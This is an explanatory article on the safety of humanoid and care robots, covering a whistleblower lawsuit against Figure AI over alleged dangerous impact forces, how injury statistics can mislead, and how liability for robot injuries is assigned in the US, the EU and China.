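Figure AI, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots for factories and, eventually, homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

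According to the complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel found in his first week that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots. In July 2025 he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 model. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed", that its blows reached twenty times the pain threshold, and that by his calculation they had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a stainless-steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a gash ¼ inch (6 mm) deep.

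Other allegations concern safeguards against the robot. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* lists a lack of reliable presence sensing, a robot that came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, and a dropped plan to certify the emergency stop. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that the chief engineer allegedly removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. Gruendel had set up an anonymous survey for injuries and near misses, but some employees took their concerns to him directly.

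Figure denies all this. A spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise weeks earlier, and that on 2 September 2025 the company gave him a change in business direction as the reason. As of early December 2026, none of the claims had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

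| Allegation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Impacts at twenty times the pain threshold | Raw force readings, the type of measuring device, the body part whose threshold Gruendel used |
| The refrigerator punch | The door, the robot's log, the employee's testimony |
| No reliable presence sensing | Test results for the sensors, with people at different distances |
| Safety features removed | Design records and messages from the time |

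The force figures need the most care. If the robot struck a rigidly mounted device, the force on a head that can move would be about a third lower than the reading, according to ISO's spring model with 4.4 kg for the head and, for illustration, 5 kg for the robot's arm. That would still exceed the force that Gruendel says fractures a skull. His two comparisons also imply that a skull breaks at less than ten times the pain threshold he used. That is plausible if he used the threshold for a brief impact on a less sensitive part of the body, but hardly plausible if he used ISO's 130 N limit for the skull, since it usually takes a few thousand newtons to fracture a skull in laboratory tests.

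A verdict may not answer these questions. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, lists the suit's three grounds, which all concern why Gruendel lost his job. One of the laws he is suing under protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation, so he could win without proving that the robots are dangerous. Another presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint is retaliation, unless the employer rebuts this. Figure could win by showing that he performed badly, even if every measurement was right. The company also melted down most of its Figure 02 robots in September 2026 to protect hardware details, so an outside expert would have few left to test.

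The allegations are circulating as if they were findings. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* lists reports of the refrigerator punch among "real-world incidents", but the only public source for that event so far is one side's claims in a lawsuit.

### Which step failed

The table sorts the cases by the step that most likely went wrong.

| Case | Step that failed | Had the machine recognised a person? |
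|---|---|---|
| Falls from hoists | Human use, then stability | No, it has no such sensing |
| People trapped in bed rails | Human use and the design of the gap | No, it has no such sensing |
| Skin and joint injuries from gait trainers | Position, then force | No, a therapist fitted the device |
| Fractures in exoskeletons | Force, perhaps position | No, the wearer or a therapist fitted it |
| Shopping-centre robot, 2016 | Detection or position, disputed | Yes, if the company is right |
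| Xinjiang kick, 2026 | Human use, probably with no detection running | Unknown, probably not |
| Refrigerator punch (alleged) | A malfunction, with too much force | Unknown |

None of the seven cases clearly involves a robot that recognised a person correctly and then acted unsafely, though the 2016 collision might. The clear examples come from simulation. In some runs of the bathing benchmark, for instance, the scripted method reached the right body part and then pressed too hard.

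A robot can fail in this way only if it both recognises people and touches them. Almost none outside laboratories do both, so we can't yet conclude that the danger is only theoretical. People's Daily (2026) reports that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 97% of the world total. Most went to work that involves no personal care, so we can infer little from that figure about the risk of being washed or lifted by one.

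The few hands-on trials are too small to fill the gap. Even if nobody had been hurt in the combined 384 trials run by RABBIT's makers and Hao and colleagues, under the 3/n rule injuries could still occur in up to 0.8% of tasks.

Under-reporting weakens a clean record further. If staff report only a share r of injuries, then n tasks with no reports support only

injury rate ≤ 3 / (n × r)

If only one injury in twenty is reported, the injury rate over 100,000 washes could be as high as one in 1,700. Nobody knows what share of injuries from care robots is reported, but experience with bed rails suggests that it is very low for anything short of a death. For a low injury count to be informative, a company therefore has to publish the number of tasks and look for injuries itself, for example by having a nurse check the skin after a sample of washes.

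### Who pays after an injury

Suppose a washing robot's elbow traps a resident's hand against a bed rail. The manual required carers to lower the rail first, but the care home had never trained its night staff, and the carer on duty left the rail up. A slimmer elbow would have prevented the injury. The resident could have a claim against the home for poor training and against the manufacturer for the design, and the two would then dispute their shares of the liability. If another company supplied the software that located the hand, it may join the dispute. Nisevic and Ge point out that a fault in one module can spread through parts from several suppliers, which makes responsibility harder to trace.

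In the United States, a claim against the maker would typically allege a design defect and a failure to warn. CLM, an association of insurance-claims professionals, gives the example of a home robot that misreads a child's movement, extends its arm and cuts the child's face. A lawsuit could also reveal that the robot had been filming the child's bedroom, leading to a second claim over privacy.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against manufacturers. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and, as the blog Failure First notes, explicitly counts software as a product, which would include a robot's VLA. An injured person must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker also remains responsible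 for updates under its control, which matters for robots whose policies change every month.

The kick made liability a public question in China, where the overseas edition of People's Daily asked in an October 2026 headline who is responsible if a robot injures someone. The country's Civil Code already requires organisers of public events to take reasonable care of the people who attend. It also requires a person whose carelessness causes harm to pay for it, which could include whoever was operating the robot. Under the Code, a victim of a defective product can claim from either the manufacturer or the seller. Shanghai's 2024 guidelines for humanoids, as ScienceAlert summarises them, add that robots must not threaten human security and that manufacturers must train users, so a court could ask whether Unitree had warned the organisers to keep the audience back.

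Who is responsible in the boy's case depends on what the robot was sensing. If it was replaying a preset routine, the organisers look most responsible, because they let children stand within reach of a machine that could not detect them. Unitree might still be liable for selling a robot that can kick with no person detector running. If a detector was running and got the distance wrong, the case against Unitree is much stronger. Nisevic and Ge argue that the debate started with the wrong question, and that it is more pressing to ask why the robot was able to hurt a child at all.

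Some lawyers want strict liability for all harm from AI, so that the maker pays even if no one proves it made a mistake. They argue that a victim can hardly show what was wrong with a neural network of billions of numbers. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls the idea understandable but argues against applying it to every case.

A person with dementia or an infant cannot testify about what happened, and the manufacturer holds the logs, so an ordinary claim may be hopeless. But carers also hurt people, and their own backs, when they lift by hand, and holding the manufacturer liable for every bruise could keep a robot off the market that would have hurt fewer people. A narrower rule would suit care better. It would require the manufacturer to record each contact (the camera images, the estimated position of the body, the commanded movement, the measured force, the software version and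 who was in control), and a court would presume that the robot was at fault if the record was missing.
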